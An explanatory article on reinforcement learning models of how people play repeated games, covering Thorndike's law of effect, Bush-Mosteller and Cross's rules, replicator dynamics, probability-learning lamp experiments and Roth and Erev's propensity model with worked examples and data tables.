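# Reinforcement learning models of how people play repeated games

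## Repeated games in the laboratory and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning models of game play describe how people change their choices when they play the same game many times for money. They use an old idea from the study of animal learning, that a reward makes the behaviour just before it more likely to recur, to predict how often each player will choose each option as the rounds go by. Psychologists proposed the first such models in the 1950s. Erev, Roth and colleagues recount in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007) that interest then waned because larger and more varied experiments contradicted the models. Interest returned among economists in the 1990s, when Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, tracked behaviour in three quite different games with one small family of learning rules.

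### What happens in an experiment

In game theory, a game is any situation in which a person's earnings depend on other people's choices as well as her own. In the simplest kind, two players each pick one of two actions without knowing the other's choice, and a payoff table lists what both earn for each of the four combinations. In a repeated game experiment, people play such a game round after round and keep what they earn.

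In a good example of these experiments, Erev and colleagues generated 40 games at random. Each person played only one of them, 500 times, against the same anonymous opponent over a computer network. The numbers in the payoff table were chances of winning 4 cents, so a player who won every round would have earned $20 on top of the fee for turning up. Both players knew the table. After each round, a player learned which action the opponent had chosen and whether she had won, but not whether the opponent had won.

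Experiments also differ in whether players keep the same opponent, which affects what a learning model can explain. Someone who faces the same person for 500 rounds may punish or mislead them in order to influence later rounds, rather than simply responding to past payoffs. The experiments that Roth and Erev analysed avoided this by giving each player a new opponent in each of ten rounds while keeping her in the same role, so she gained experience of the game without building up a history with any one opponent. In *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, players played 60 rounds of a constant-sum game (one in which the two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every cell), some with a fixed opponent and some with a randomly chosen one. They also stated in every round what they expected the opponent to do.

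Experiments also differ in what players know. An experimenter can show players the whole payoff table and report the opponent's choice after each round, show them only their own payoffs in the table, or tell them only what they have just earned. In the last condition, a player can still learn from her realised payoff, the amount she earned from the action she chose, but she cannot work out the forgone payoff, which is what the other action would have earned in the same round.

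The "best shot" game in Roth and Erev's paper gives some idea of how much it matters whether players know each other's payoffs. Player 1 names a quantity of a shared good to provide, and player 2 sees this and names another. Both benefit from the larger of the two quantities, but each pays for the quantity they named. Game theory predicts that player 1 will provide nothing and leave player 2 to provide four units, for profits of $3.70 and $0.42. Some groups knew that both players had the same payoff table, while others knew only their own payoffs. The predicted outcome was the most common one by round 10 in both conditions. But play moved towards it faster with full information, and that was the only condition in which every player 1 learned to provide nothing.

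### Equilibrium, and play that drifts

The standard prediction for a game is its Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could raise her expected payoff by changing only her own. A strategy can be a single action, or it can be mixed, meaning that the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit any predictable choice. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games always have an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

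An equilibrium of this kind is a set of fixed numbers, the same for round 1 as for round 500, but people's choices change as they play. In one of Erev and colleagues' games, player 1 won with probability 0.88 if both players chose A, 0.38 if she chose A and her opponent B, 0.40 if she chose B and her opponent A, and 0.55 if both chose B. In equilibrium she chooses A about 23% of the time. Among the nine pairs who played this game, player 1 chose A 52% of the time in the first hundred rounds, and 47%, 34%, 34% and 34% of the time in the next four blocks of a hundred. These players moved towards the equilibrium over the first 300 rounds, then stopped well short of it. Their opponents began almost exactly at their own equilibrium share of A, 26%, and hardly moved.

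Equilibrium theory describes where play ends up but not how it gets there. This leaves a lot unexplained, since play may take a very long time to reach equilibrium or may go somewhere else. Two more games from Roth and Erev's paper show the problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 1,000 tokens and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In the market game, several buyers (nine in most sessions) bid for one object worth 1,000 tokens to each of them. In both games, the equilibrium that excludes empty threats gives everything, or nearly everything, to one side. Experimenters ran both games in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. By the tenth round of the market game, between almost 40% and over 70% of all bids, depending on the country, were at the highest feasible prices. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand in round 1 was 500 tokens in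 every country. By round 10 it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel and split between 550 and 600 in Japan. Play thus followed very different paths in the two games, even though the predicted endpoints are nearly identical. Explaining those paths requires a theory of how experience in one round changes choice in the next.

Erev and colleagues point out that games whose only equilibrium is mixed are a particularly hard test for equilibrium theory. At the equilibrium, every mixture gives a player the same expected payoff against what her opponent is doing, so she has no positive incentive to keep to her own probabilities. For the same reason, these games are useful for comparing the theory with models of learning. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of such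 a game, and a reinforcement model with a single adjustable parameter predicted the choices better than equilibrium did.

### Two regularities from psychology

The learning models are based on two findings from psychology, made long before anyone applied them to games. Roth and Erev trace the first, the law of effect, to work that Edward Thorndike published in 1898. Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could escape by making a particular movement, such as turning a button, and recorded how they came to make that movement sooner. Thorndike (1911) stated the law in full in *Animal intelligence*. Of several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur, while those followed by discomfort become less likely. The effect grows with the amount of satisfaction or discomfort.

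Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by behaviour rather than feeling, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. Game experiments use money instead, so the size of the reward is a known number. This leaves open whether a payoff of zero counts as a discomfort, which should weaken the action, or as neutral.

Thorndike paired the law of effect with a law of exercise, by which repetition itself strengthens a response, but he argued that repetition alone could not explain learning. If an animal starts out twice as likely to make a useless movement as a useful one, repetition alone could never lead it to prefer the useful one, so something about the result must also matter. He also held that the result must come quickly. He expected a cat to learn readily to turn a button that opened the door after one second, but almost certainly never to learn it if the door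 took 500 seconds to open. By that standard, a game that shows the payoff on the screen at once is a good place to look for the law of effect.

The power law of practice concerns speed. Learning is fast at first and slows with experience, and in its usual form, which Roth and Erev date back at least to a study of 1936, the time $T$ that a task takes after $P$ rounds of practice is

$$T = aP^{-b},$$

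where $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $a$ is 10 seconds and $b$ is one half, the first attempt takes 10 seconds, the fourth 5, the sixteenth 2.5. Each further halving costs four times as much practice in total.

The power function has not held up well as the exact formula for how practice improves performance. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) recounts that it came to be regarded as a law in 1981, when Newell and Rosenbloom found that it fitted 15 out of 15 data sets better than an exponential function, and that it lost this standing when later researchers stopped averaging over people. With an exponential function, each trial removes a constant proportion of the improvement still to be made, whereas with a power function that proportion shrinks. An average of exponential curves can look like a power curve because people learn at different speeds, so everybody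 contributes to the average improvement early in practice but only the slow learners do later. When Heathcote and colleagues fitted individuals separately in 2000, across 17 data sets, the exponential function fitted better in the majority of cases. Evans and colleagues found that an exponential function with an initial delay, in which learning starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again, fitted better still in most tasks.

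This evidence does little to undermine models of games. All of it concerns how quickly people respond, not what they choose, and Roth and Erev required only that their model's learning curve be steep at first and flatter later, which is also true of an exponential curve. The warning about averages still applies, because most of the choice shares that experimenters report from games are averages over players, and individual players may have learned quite differently from what a smooth average curve suggests.

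### Rewards, scores and beliefs

The law of effect leaves open what a reward changes. In one interpretation, which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller formalized in 1955, each payoff directly changes the probability of choosing the action that earned it, and the player carries only these probabilities from one round to the next. In the other, the player keeps a score for each action, such as its total earnings so far in Roth and Erev's model. Payoffs change the scores, and a separate rule computes the probabilities from them. In belief learning, the player instead uses past play to estimate what the opponent will do, for instance by counting how often the opponent has chosen each action (a method called fictitious play), and favours actions that do well against that estimate.

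A small game lets the reader compare the three by hand. Row chooses Up or Down, Column chooses Left or Right, and each cell below gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. Column would switch to Right from Up-Left and to Left from Down-Right, while Row would switch to Down from Up-Right and to Up from Down-Left. An equilibrium also can't have one player choosing a single action while the other mixes, because the other would then have a single best reply. Both players must therefore mix, and a player is willing to mix only if her two actions have the same average payoff.

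Let $q$ be the probability that Column plays Left. Up then earns Row $q$ on average, and Down earns $0.5(1-q)$. The two are equal when $q = 1/3$. Let $p$ be the probability that Row plays Up. Left earns Column $1-p$ and Right earns $p$, which are equal when $p = 1/2$. The only equilibrium of a single round therefore has Row playing Up with probability 1/2 and Column playing Left with probability 1/3. Row earns 1/3 per round on average, and Column 1/2.

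Oddly, Row's probabilities in this solution depend only on Column's payoffs. If Row's payoff at Up-Left rises from 1 to 2, Row still plays Up half the time in equilibrium, while Column plays Left 1/5 of the time instead of 1/3. In laboratory games of this type, people instead lean towards the action that holds their own largest payoff, in some experiments even after 50 rounds. This is roughly what one would expect if large rewards strengthened the actions that earned them.

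Now suppose that Row and Column have played four rounds, as follows.

| Round | Row | Column | Row's realised payoff | Row's forgone payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Left | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Down | Right | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Up | Right | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Down | Right | 0.5 | 0 |

Row has played Up and Down twice each and earned a total of 1 from each, so her own earnings give her no reason to prefer either in round 5. Column's past play favors Down, because Column has chosen Left only once in four rounds and Down is the better reply whenever the probability of Left is below 1/3. Row could not know this if she saw only her own earnings.

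### From scores to choices

A model that keeps scores, whether they stand for past earnings or for expected ones, needs a rule for turning them into probabilities, and two rules dominate the literature. Write $q_k$ for the score of action $k$. The ratio rule, which Roth and Erev used, gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total score:

$$P_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_j q_j}.$$

It has a precedent in animal behaviour. In the 1960s the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons with two sources of food divided their choices between them in the same ratio as the rewards they had accumulated from each. The logit rule makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the score times a precision parameter $\lambda$:

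$$P_k = \frac{e^{\lambda q_k}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda q_j}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the player ignores the scores and chooses every action equally often. When $\lambda$ is large, she almost always chooses the action with the highest score. One can derive the rule by assuming that she always chooses the action that looks best to her but sees each payoff with random noise. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that the logit form follows when the noise is independent across actions and has an extreme value distribution.

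The two rules can give very different probabilities for the same scores. If Up has a score of 3 and Down has a score of 1, the probability of Up is 0.75 under the ratio rule and 0.88 under the logit rule with $\lambda = 1$. Adding 10 to both scores lowers the ratio rule's probability to 13/24, or 0.54, but leaves the logit rule's at 0.88, because the logit rule depends only on the difference between the scores. Multiplying both scores by 10, as one would by counting in dimes rather than dollars, leaves the ratio rule's probability unchanged but makes Up almost certain under the logit rule unless $\lambda$ shrinks to match. The logit rule works with any scores, but the ratio rule breaks down if scores turn negative, so a model that uses it needs a special way to handle losses.

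## The view that rewards change choice probabilities directly

Bush and Mosteller set out their model in an article of 1951 and then in their book of 1955. An event such as a reward moves the probability of a response part of the way towards a target:

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,p + a\lambda.$$

Here $a$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the target, which lies between 0 and 1. An event with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.55 and a probability of 0.9 to 0.91. Psychologists call this the linear model because the new probability is a linear function of the old one.

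These models keep no memory beyond the choice probabilities, partly because of what Bush and Mosteller meant by learning. Suppes and Atkinson (1959), in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I. The Theory*, quote their definition, which counts any systematic change in behaviour as learning, whether or not it benefits the learner. On that definition, a theory of learning has to track behaviour, and the probability of a response already describes behaviour. The other reason is mathematical, since one can derive exact predictions for a whole experiment if the next step depends only on the present state. Suppes and Atkinson call assumptions of this kind necessary for a strict derivation. *Some Asymptotic Properties of Luce's Beta Learning Model* mentions learning theorists such as Hull and Spence, who instead thought that an underlying "response strength" might explain overt behaviour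 best. Response strength is close to what economists would later call a score.

### Cross's rule

John Cross brought the linear model into economics. Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, applied it to a monopolist and to a simple market, and he extended the approach in a book of 1983. His main change was to make the step proportional to the payoff. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that a player chooses action $i$ and earns $u$. Then

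$$p_i \to p_i + \theta u(1-p_i), \qquad p_j \to (1-\theta u)\,p_j \ \text{ for every other action } j,$$

where $\theta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The chosen action gains a share $\theta u$ of the probability it does not yet have, and the other actions shrink in proportion to pay for it.

If Row starts with a 0.5 probability of choosing Up and $\theta = 0.2$, the rule gives the following over the four rounds of the small game between Row and Column.

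| Round | Row's action | Realised payoff | Probability of Up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 1 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| 2 | Down | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 |
| 3 | Up | 0 | 0.54 |
| 4 | Down | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486 |

Row has earned exactly 1 from each action, yet she now leans slightly towards Down, partly because of the order of the rounds. Each new reward reduces the probability that earlier rewards built up for the other action, so the same four rounds in reverse would have left her at 0.524.

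### Path independence

The linear model is path independent, meaning that once we know a player's current probabilities, it makes no difference how she reached them. Suppose one player is about to start her first round with a probability of 0.5 for Up, and another player's probability has returned to 0.5 after 300 rounds. A payoff of 1 from Up moves both of them to 0.6, so the experienced player learns as fast as the beginner. The order of events still matters, as the reversed example shows, but only through its effect on the current probability.

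Path independence fits the power law of practice only loosely. A learning curve can still be steep at first and flat later, because steps towards an action get smaller as its probability nears 1 and has less room to rise. But the rule doesn't make a player less responsive merely because she has played for a long time. If the game changed after 300 rounds, she would adapt as quickly as a novice with the same probabilities.

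An experimenter can see a player's choices and rewards but not the probabilities. To work out those probabilities, she has to apply the rule forward from round 1, so her forecast of the next choice depends on every earlier round. Mathematicians call a sequence with this dependence a chain of infinite order. Lamperti and Suppes, in *Chains of Infinite Order*, describe how Samuel Karlin instead treated the probabilities themselves as the states of a Markov process (a random process whose next step depends only on its present state). The theory remained difficult, and Suppes and Atkinson gave the linear model's mathematical intractability as the main reason for their "relative neglect" of it.

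### Payoffs that disappoint

Under Cross's rule, a player never becomes less likely to repeat the action she has just chosen, because its probability changes by $\theta u(1-p)$ and none of the three factors can be negative. The worst possible payoff leaves every probability unchanged, as in round 3 above. An action becomes less likely only when the player chooses another one and earns something from it. The rule therefore omits Thorndike's idea that discomfort weakens the action that led to it. Computer scientists call the same scheme "linear reward-inaction" (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*).

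One way to restore them is to give the player an aspiration level $A$, a payoff that she regards as neither good nor bad. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin published a model of this kind in 2000, and Michael Macy and Andreas Flache another in 2002. In its simplest form, the probability of the chosen action changes as follows:

$$p \to \begin{cases} p + \theta(u-A)(1-p) & \text{if } u \ge A,\\ p - \theta(A-u)\,p & \text{if } u < A. \end{cases}$$

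With $A = 0.5$, Row's probability of Up goes to 0.55 after round 1, stays there after round 2, falls to 0.495 after round 3 and stays there after round 4. The payoffs of 0.5 from Down, which were the only ones that lowered the probability of Up before, now leave it unchanged, while the payoff of 0 from Up now lowers it.

Much depends on how the aspiration is set. Börgers and Sarin let it move towards the payoffs the player has been getting, so a payoff that once pleased her may later disappoint. Macy and Flache studied social dilemmas, and a prisoner's dilemma shows why aspirations matter there. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator she exploits earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players aspire to 2, mutual defection disappoints them and mutual cooperation satisfies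 them. A lucky run of mutual cooperation can then keep itself going, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single round.

### Small steps and the replicator dynamics

To see where Cross's rule tends to go, we can average over what might happen in one round. Let $U_i$ be the expected payoff of action $i$ against the opponent's current behaviour. With probability $p_i$ the player chooses $i$, and its probability rises by $\theta U_i(1-p_i)$ on average. With probability $p_j$ she chooses some other action $j$, and the probability of $i$ falls by $\theta U_j p_i$ on average. Adding these up gives

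$$E[\Delta p_i] = \theta p_i U_i(1-p_i) - \sum_{j \ne i} \theta p_j U_j p_i = \theta p_i\,(U_i - \bar U), \qquad \bar U = \sum_j p_j U_j.$$

An action tends to gain probability if it pays more than the player's current average payoff, and to lose probability if it pays less, even though the player never calculates an average or compares two payoffs.

It follows that if the opponent's behaviour stays fixed, the player's expected payoff rises each round by $\theta$ times the variance of the $U_i$ under her own probabilities, so it never falls. *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023) reports a 2004 result by Börgers, Morales and Sarin that any rule whose performance improves from one period to the next in a constant environment must be a generalised form of Cross's rule. This is a strong point in the rule's favour, but the environment is not constant when the opponent is also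 learning.

The formula for the expected change was already familiar from biology. In evolutionary game theory, the replicator dynamics describe a large population containing several types, whose shares $x_i$ change according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $f_i$ is the fitness of type $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the population. A type spreads if it does better than average. Replace types by actions, shares by probabilities and fitness by payoff, and the right-hand side is the expected change under Cross's rule, apart from the factor $\theta$.

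In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved a theorem that makes this resemblance precise. Suppose two players use Cross's rule with step size $\theta$ for $m$ rounds, and $\theta$ shrinks toward zero while $m$ grows so that $m\theta$ approaches a fixed time $t$. Their choice probabilities then converge in probability to the solution of the replicator equations at time $t$. This happens because each payoff changes the choice probabilities so little that luck averages out over many rounds, leaving only the average change. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 and found that they followed the replicator paths closely. These paths lead to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and circle the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies without reaching it.

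Row and Column would circle too. If $p$ is the probability of Up and $q$ the probability of Left, the replicator equations for their game are

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(1.5q-0.5), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

Starting from $p = q = 0.5$, Row drifts towards Up, Column responds by drifting towards Right, Row then turns to Down, and Column turns back to Left. The quantity $p(1-p)(1-q)\sqrt{q}$ stays constant, so the players eventually return to where they began. Their average probabilities over a full cycle equal the equilibrium probabilities, 1/2 for Up and 1/3 for Left. An experimenter who looked only at long-run averages might conclude that the players were in equilibrium, even though both players' probabilities keep changing.

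With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Cross's rule changes a probability by at most $\theta/4$ per round in expectation, where $\theta$ is the step size. A player with a step size of 0.001 would move by at most 0.125 in expectation over 500 rounds, which is less than many real players move. If Cross's rule describes these players at all, their steps must be larger, and luck must then affect their play more than it does in the replicator equations, which describe the limit of small steps. The equations are therefore better for showing the direction in which reinforcement pushes players than for forecasting what a particular pair will do.

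The result also depends on what counts as a reward. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin gave conditions under which the learning model approaches the replicator dynamics, and found that a further effect, which they call probability matching, appears when those conditions fail. A high aspiration level can produce a similar effect. Suppose that Row aspires to 1, so that no payoff exceeds her aspiration, and Column plays Left half the time. Up then falls short of her aspiration by 0.5 on average and Down by 0.75. The expected change in the probability of Up is $\theta[0.75(1-p)^2 - 0.5p^2]$, which is zero at $p \approx 0.55$. Row keeps mixing indefinitely, even though Up pays twice as much as Down, because falling short with either action makes her more likely to choose the other.

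### Getting stuck on one action

As Norman points out, a player using Cross's rule never again tries an action whose probability has reached 0. If she starts out mixing and $\theta u$ is below 1, her probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, but the probability of one action may approach 1 so quickly that she never switches again, which theorists call absorption.

It can happen by pure luck. Suppose that Up always pays 0.5, that $\theta = 1$, and that the player starts at 0.5. If she chooses Up, its probability rises to 0.75, then to 0.875, and so on. The chance that she chooses Up in every round for ever is

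$$0.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.875 \times \cdots \approx 0.29.$$

This holds however high the payoff from Down is, because she never finds out what it is. With $\theta = 0.2$, the chance of such an unbroken run from the first round falls to about 0.003. She might still get stuck later, but a small step size gives her far more time to discover the better action.

In a game, both players can get stuck repeating their actions only if both earn something from them. Row and Column can't get stuck, because one of them earns zero in every cell of their table. That player's action stops becoming more likely, so she eventually tries the other one. Replacing each payoff $x$ with $0.1 + 0.9x$ leaves the equilibrium unchanged and makes the expected changes in choice probabilities 10% smaller, but it also lets the players get stuck in any cell. At any moment each player has an action with a probability of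 at least one half, and the chance that both will play those actions forever is above some fixed positive number, whatever has happened so far. The players are therefore certain to get stuck eventually.

This is consistent with the theorem about the replicator dynamics, which concerns play up to a fixed time $t$ as the steps shrink, whereas absorption concerns endless play with a fixed step size. Still, adding a small constant to everyone's payoffs can change where play finally settles, which is an uncomfortable feature of the model. If the model includes aspirations, a payoff below the aspiration level will move a player away from an action even if she was choosing it with probability 1, so she can stay with a single action only if its payoffs keep meeting her aspiration level.

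### Guessing lamps

Psychologists tested the linear model first on individuals, in what they called probability-learning experiments. A person guesses over and over which of two lamps will light, and then sees which one does. The experimenter lights one lamp on a fixed share $\pi$ of the rounds, whatever the person guesses. William Estes and Cletus Burke developed a version of the linear model for this task, in which the probability of guessing a lamp moves towards 1 by a step $\theta$ whenever that lamp lights and towards 0 whenever it doesn't. On average,

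$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\theta)p + \theta\pi,$$

so $p$ approaches $\pi$. If a lamp lights 60% of the time, people should end up guessing it 60% of the time, which would make them right on only 52% of rounds. Always guessing that lamp would make them right on 60%.

This surprising prediction was fairly accurate with two lamps. *A Generalization of Stimulus Sampling Theory* (Atkinson, 1960) reproduces data that Gardner published in 1957. Over rounds 286 to 450, people guessed a 60% lamp 61.8% of the time and a 70% lamp 72.1% of the time. With three lamps, they guessed a 60% lamp about 68% of the time and a 70% lamp about 80% of the time. These rates are well above matching, although the linear model makes the same prediction for any number of lamps.

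Matching is not evidence for Cross's rule. In the lamp experiments, a wrong guess strengthens the other response because the lamp shows that the other guess would have been right. In game terms, people saw their forgone payoffs. If correct guesses had a payoff of 1 and wrong guesses had no effect, Cross's rule would push people past 60% and towards always guessing the more common lamp.

### From lamps to games

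Richard Atkinson and Patrick Suppes (1958) turned the lamp-prediction task into a game in *An Analysis of Two-Person Game Situations in Terms of Statistical Learning Theory*. They seated 120 Stanford undergraduates in pairs at opposite ends of a table, with panels between them, for 200 rounds. In each round, both students pressed one of two keys to predict which of two lamps would light. Their two choices together determined the chance that player A would be right and player B wrong. Otherwise B was right and A wrong, so the game was constant-sum. The experimenters had told the students that they were working on "completely different and independent problems". Only one student guessed otherwise, and the experimenters replaced that pair.

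The three groups had 20 pairs each. In the Mixed group, the equilibrium required both players to randomize between their actions. In the Pure group, each player had a single equilibrium action. In the Sure group, each player had an action at least as good as their other one, whatever the opponent did.

In a second experiment, without the deception, Atkinson and Suppes (1957, *An Analysis of a Two-Person Interaction Situation*) told 88 students that their success would depend on the other person's key as well as their own. The students played 210 rounds of games in which both players could be right or both wrong. These students didn't see the payoff table either. The table below gives the share of rounds in which each player chose the first of her two actions, over the last 60 rounds of the first experiment and the last 90 of the second.

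| Group | A, predicted | A, observed | B, predicted | B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told of the game: Mixed | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Not told of the game: Pure | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
| Not told of the game: Sure | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.700 | 0.731 |
| Told of the game: Mixed | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Told of the game: Sure | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.143 | 0.158 |

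Only one of the ten differences, for player A in the first Sure group, was statistically significant. The equilibrium predictions were much worse. In equilibrium, both players in the first experiment's Pure and Sure groups would always choose the first action, but no individual chose it in more than 84% of the final rounds. In the second experiment's Mixed group, both players would choose the first action a fifth of the time in equilibrium, but player A chose it more than half the time.

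These results are impressive, particularly since nobody had adjusted the predictions to fit the data, but they mostly support a family of models rather than the linear model alone. The predictions came from a simpler Markov model with no gradually changing choice probability. In it, a player sticks with one key and, whenever the lamp favours the other, switches to it with probability $\theta$. Atkinson and Suppes point out in *Applications of a Markov Model to Two-Person Noncooperative Games* that the linear model implies the same long-run averages for the second experiment. For the first, the linear model determines player A's figures of 0.600 and 0.667 in the Mixed and Pure groups, but otherwise only relates the two players' averages without determining either. Because the two models' averages are so similar, they can't show whether learning is gradual or all-or-nothing.

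Neither model matched the finer detail of the data. The Markov model implies that players in the first experiment could never switch keys at the same moment, since one of them had always just been right. In the Mixed group, both switched after 11% to 28% of rounds, depending on what they had just played. The linear model allows for that, but it implies too little variation between people. Atkinson and Suppes simulated it on an IBM 650 computer with nine combinations of step sizes. For player A in the Mixed group, the largest simulated standard deviation was 0.066, while the observed one was 0.079. The observed figure was also above the simulated ones in every other case. For player A in the Mixed group, the extra variation probably came from some difference between people other than learning speed, because the model predicts the same average for her at any speed.

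The experiments also differed greatly from the games that interest economists. Suppes and Atkinson explain that they first thought of testing learning theory against game theory, but decided to start close to the lamp experiments, where learning theory had already worked, and move gradually towards real games. They warned that problems arose once the experiments resembled real games very closely. None of these early experiments compared models in which rewards change choice probabilities directly with models in which rewards change scores. Erev and Roth reused some of Suppes and Atkinson's games in 1998 to test a score-based model.

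The linear model had trouble accounting for behavior once money was added. Atkinson reports a lamp experiment from his 1960 book with Suppes. One lamp lit 60% of the time, and people won a fixed sum for each correct guess and lost the same sum for each wrong one. Over rounds 141 to 240, they guessed the lamp that lit more often 59.3% of the time with nothing at stake, 64.4% with five cents at stake and 69.0% with ten. A larger step size can't produce this increase, because in the lamp version of the linear model $\theta$ affects only how fast their rate of guessing that lamp reaches 60%.

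Atkinson addressed this by letting the probability move up or down a ladder of $s$ equal steps, by at most one step per round. With $s = 1$ the model predicts matching, and with more steps it predicts that people guess the more common lamp more often. To fit the three groups he needed about 1.0, 2.3 and 3.3 steps. This accommodates the effect of money but doesn't explain why higher stakes should add steps. Cross's rule builds in the size of the payoff. But if a loss counts as 0 and a win as a positive payoff, the rule implies that people drift towards guessing the more common lamp every time, and even the ten-cent group still guessed the other lamp on nearly a third of the last hundred rounds.

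## The view that rewards add up in a score for each action

If choice probabilities are a player's only memory, a payoff moves an experienced player exactly as far as it moves a beginner with the same probabilities. Roth and Erev avoided this by having each player keep a running total of what each action has earned her, which they called its propensity. She starts with some positive propensity for every action. If she chooses action $k$ in round $t$ and earns $x$, then

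$$q_k(t+1) = q_k(t) + x, \qquad q_j(t+1) = q_j(t) \ \text{ for every other action } j,$$

and she makes her next choice by the ratio rule. If Row starts with a propensity of 1 for both Up and Down, the four rounds of the small game give the following.

| Round | Row's action | Realised payoff | Propensity of Up | Propensity of Down | Probability of Up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
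| 2 | Down | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.571 |
| 3 | Up | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.571 |
| 4 | Down | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |

Row ends at 0.5 because each action has earned her 1 in total. The same rounds in any other order would also leave her at 0.5, whereas Cross's rule took her to 0.486. But her propensities now add up to 4 instead of the initial 2, so another payoff of 1 from Up would raise its probability only to 0.6, compared with 0.667 after the same payoff in round 1.

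Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, models a player as drawing a ball from an urn, with one colour for each action. She plays the action she draws and adds balls of that colour equal in number to her payoff. As the urn fills, a payoff of the same size changes the mix less, so learning is fast at first and then slows, roughly as if the step size in Cross's rule shrank with experience. Strictly, it shrinks with earnings, so a player who earned nothing for 300 rounds would be just as responsive as at the start.

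Roth and Erev chose the rule partly because it uses only the player's own realised payoffs. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose demand is turned down doesn't find out which demands the other player would have accepted, so a learning rule that needs this information can't describe how she learns. The biologist Calvin Harley had proposed the same rule in 1981 as an approximation to evolution.

How quickly a player learns at the start depends on the sum of her initial propensities, which Roth and Erev call their strength. With initial propensities of 10 each instead of 1, Row's first payoff would have raised her probability of choosing the same action again only from 0.5 to 0.524. The effect of a given strength depends on the size of the payoffs, since multiplying every payoff by ten speeds up learning unless the initial propensities grow as well. Roth and Erev set the strength at 10 in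 games where a player could earn up to about 10 in a round. When they tried 100, early learning was somewhat slower, but they saw no other difference.

### Cutoffs, experimentation and forgetting

Roth and Erev also studied three changes to the basic model. The first is a cutoff $\mu$, which they set at 0.01. When an action's probability falls below $\mu$, its probability and propensity both become zero and the player never chooses it again. This keeps the model's long-run behavior from depending on events too rare for any experimenter to see. However, a lucky run with a poor action can push a better one below the cutoff permanently.

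The second change, experimentation, prevents this kind of loss. The chosen action receives a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the payoff, and the actions next to it split the rest. If a proposer successfully demands 7 out of 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, her propensity to demand 7 rises by 6.65 and her propensities to demand 6 and 8 rise by 0.175 each. This spread may reflect deliberate experimentation or error. It also fits an older finding that rewarding one choice strengthens similar choices, which psychologists call generalization.

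The third change is forgetting. At the end of each round, every propensity shrinks by a small proportion $\varphi$. With experimentation included, the full rule is

$$q_k \to (1-\varphi)\,[q_k + (1-\varepsilon)x], \qquad q_j \to (1-\varphi)\,[q_j + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x]$$

for the chosen action $k$ and each of its two neighbours $j$, while all other propensities just shrink. Shrinking them all in the same proportion doesn't affect the next choice, but it stops the total from growing for ever. If a player earns an average of $\bar x$ per round, the total levels off near $\bar x/\varphi$, and from then on each new payoff has about as much influence as the last. Forgetting also makes the order of events matter again. With $\varphi = 0.1$ and no experimentation, Row would end her four rounds with a probability of 0.47 for Up, because Down paid her more recently.

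### Ten rounds in four countries

Roth and Erev applied these models to the ultimatum, market and best shot games. There was too little data to estimate a starting propensity for every possible action, so they first shortened the lists of actions. Simulated proposers in the ultimatum game chose one of nine demands, from 100 to 900 tokens, and simulated responders chose the largest demand they would accept. Simulated buyers in the market game chose from eleven prices. In the best shot game, player 1 could provide zero, two or four units, so player 2 had 27 possible rules for replying.

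The starting propensities were based on what people in each country or condition did in the first two rounds, and the models generated all later play. For the ultimatum game, Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations per country, each with ten proposers and ten responders who changed partners every round. The table shows results from the version with experimentation and forgetting. The other versions gave much the same results for round 10.

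| Country | Most common demand in round 10, observed | Simulations in which it was above 500 by round 10 | Mean simulated demand, round 10 | Mean simulated demand, round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 600 | 49% | 549 | 595 |
| Japan | 550 and 600 | 16% | 516 | 553 |
| United States | 500 | 10% | 510 | 564 |
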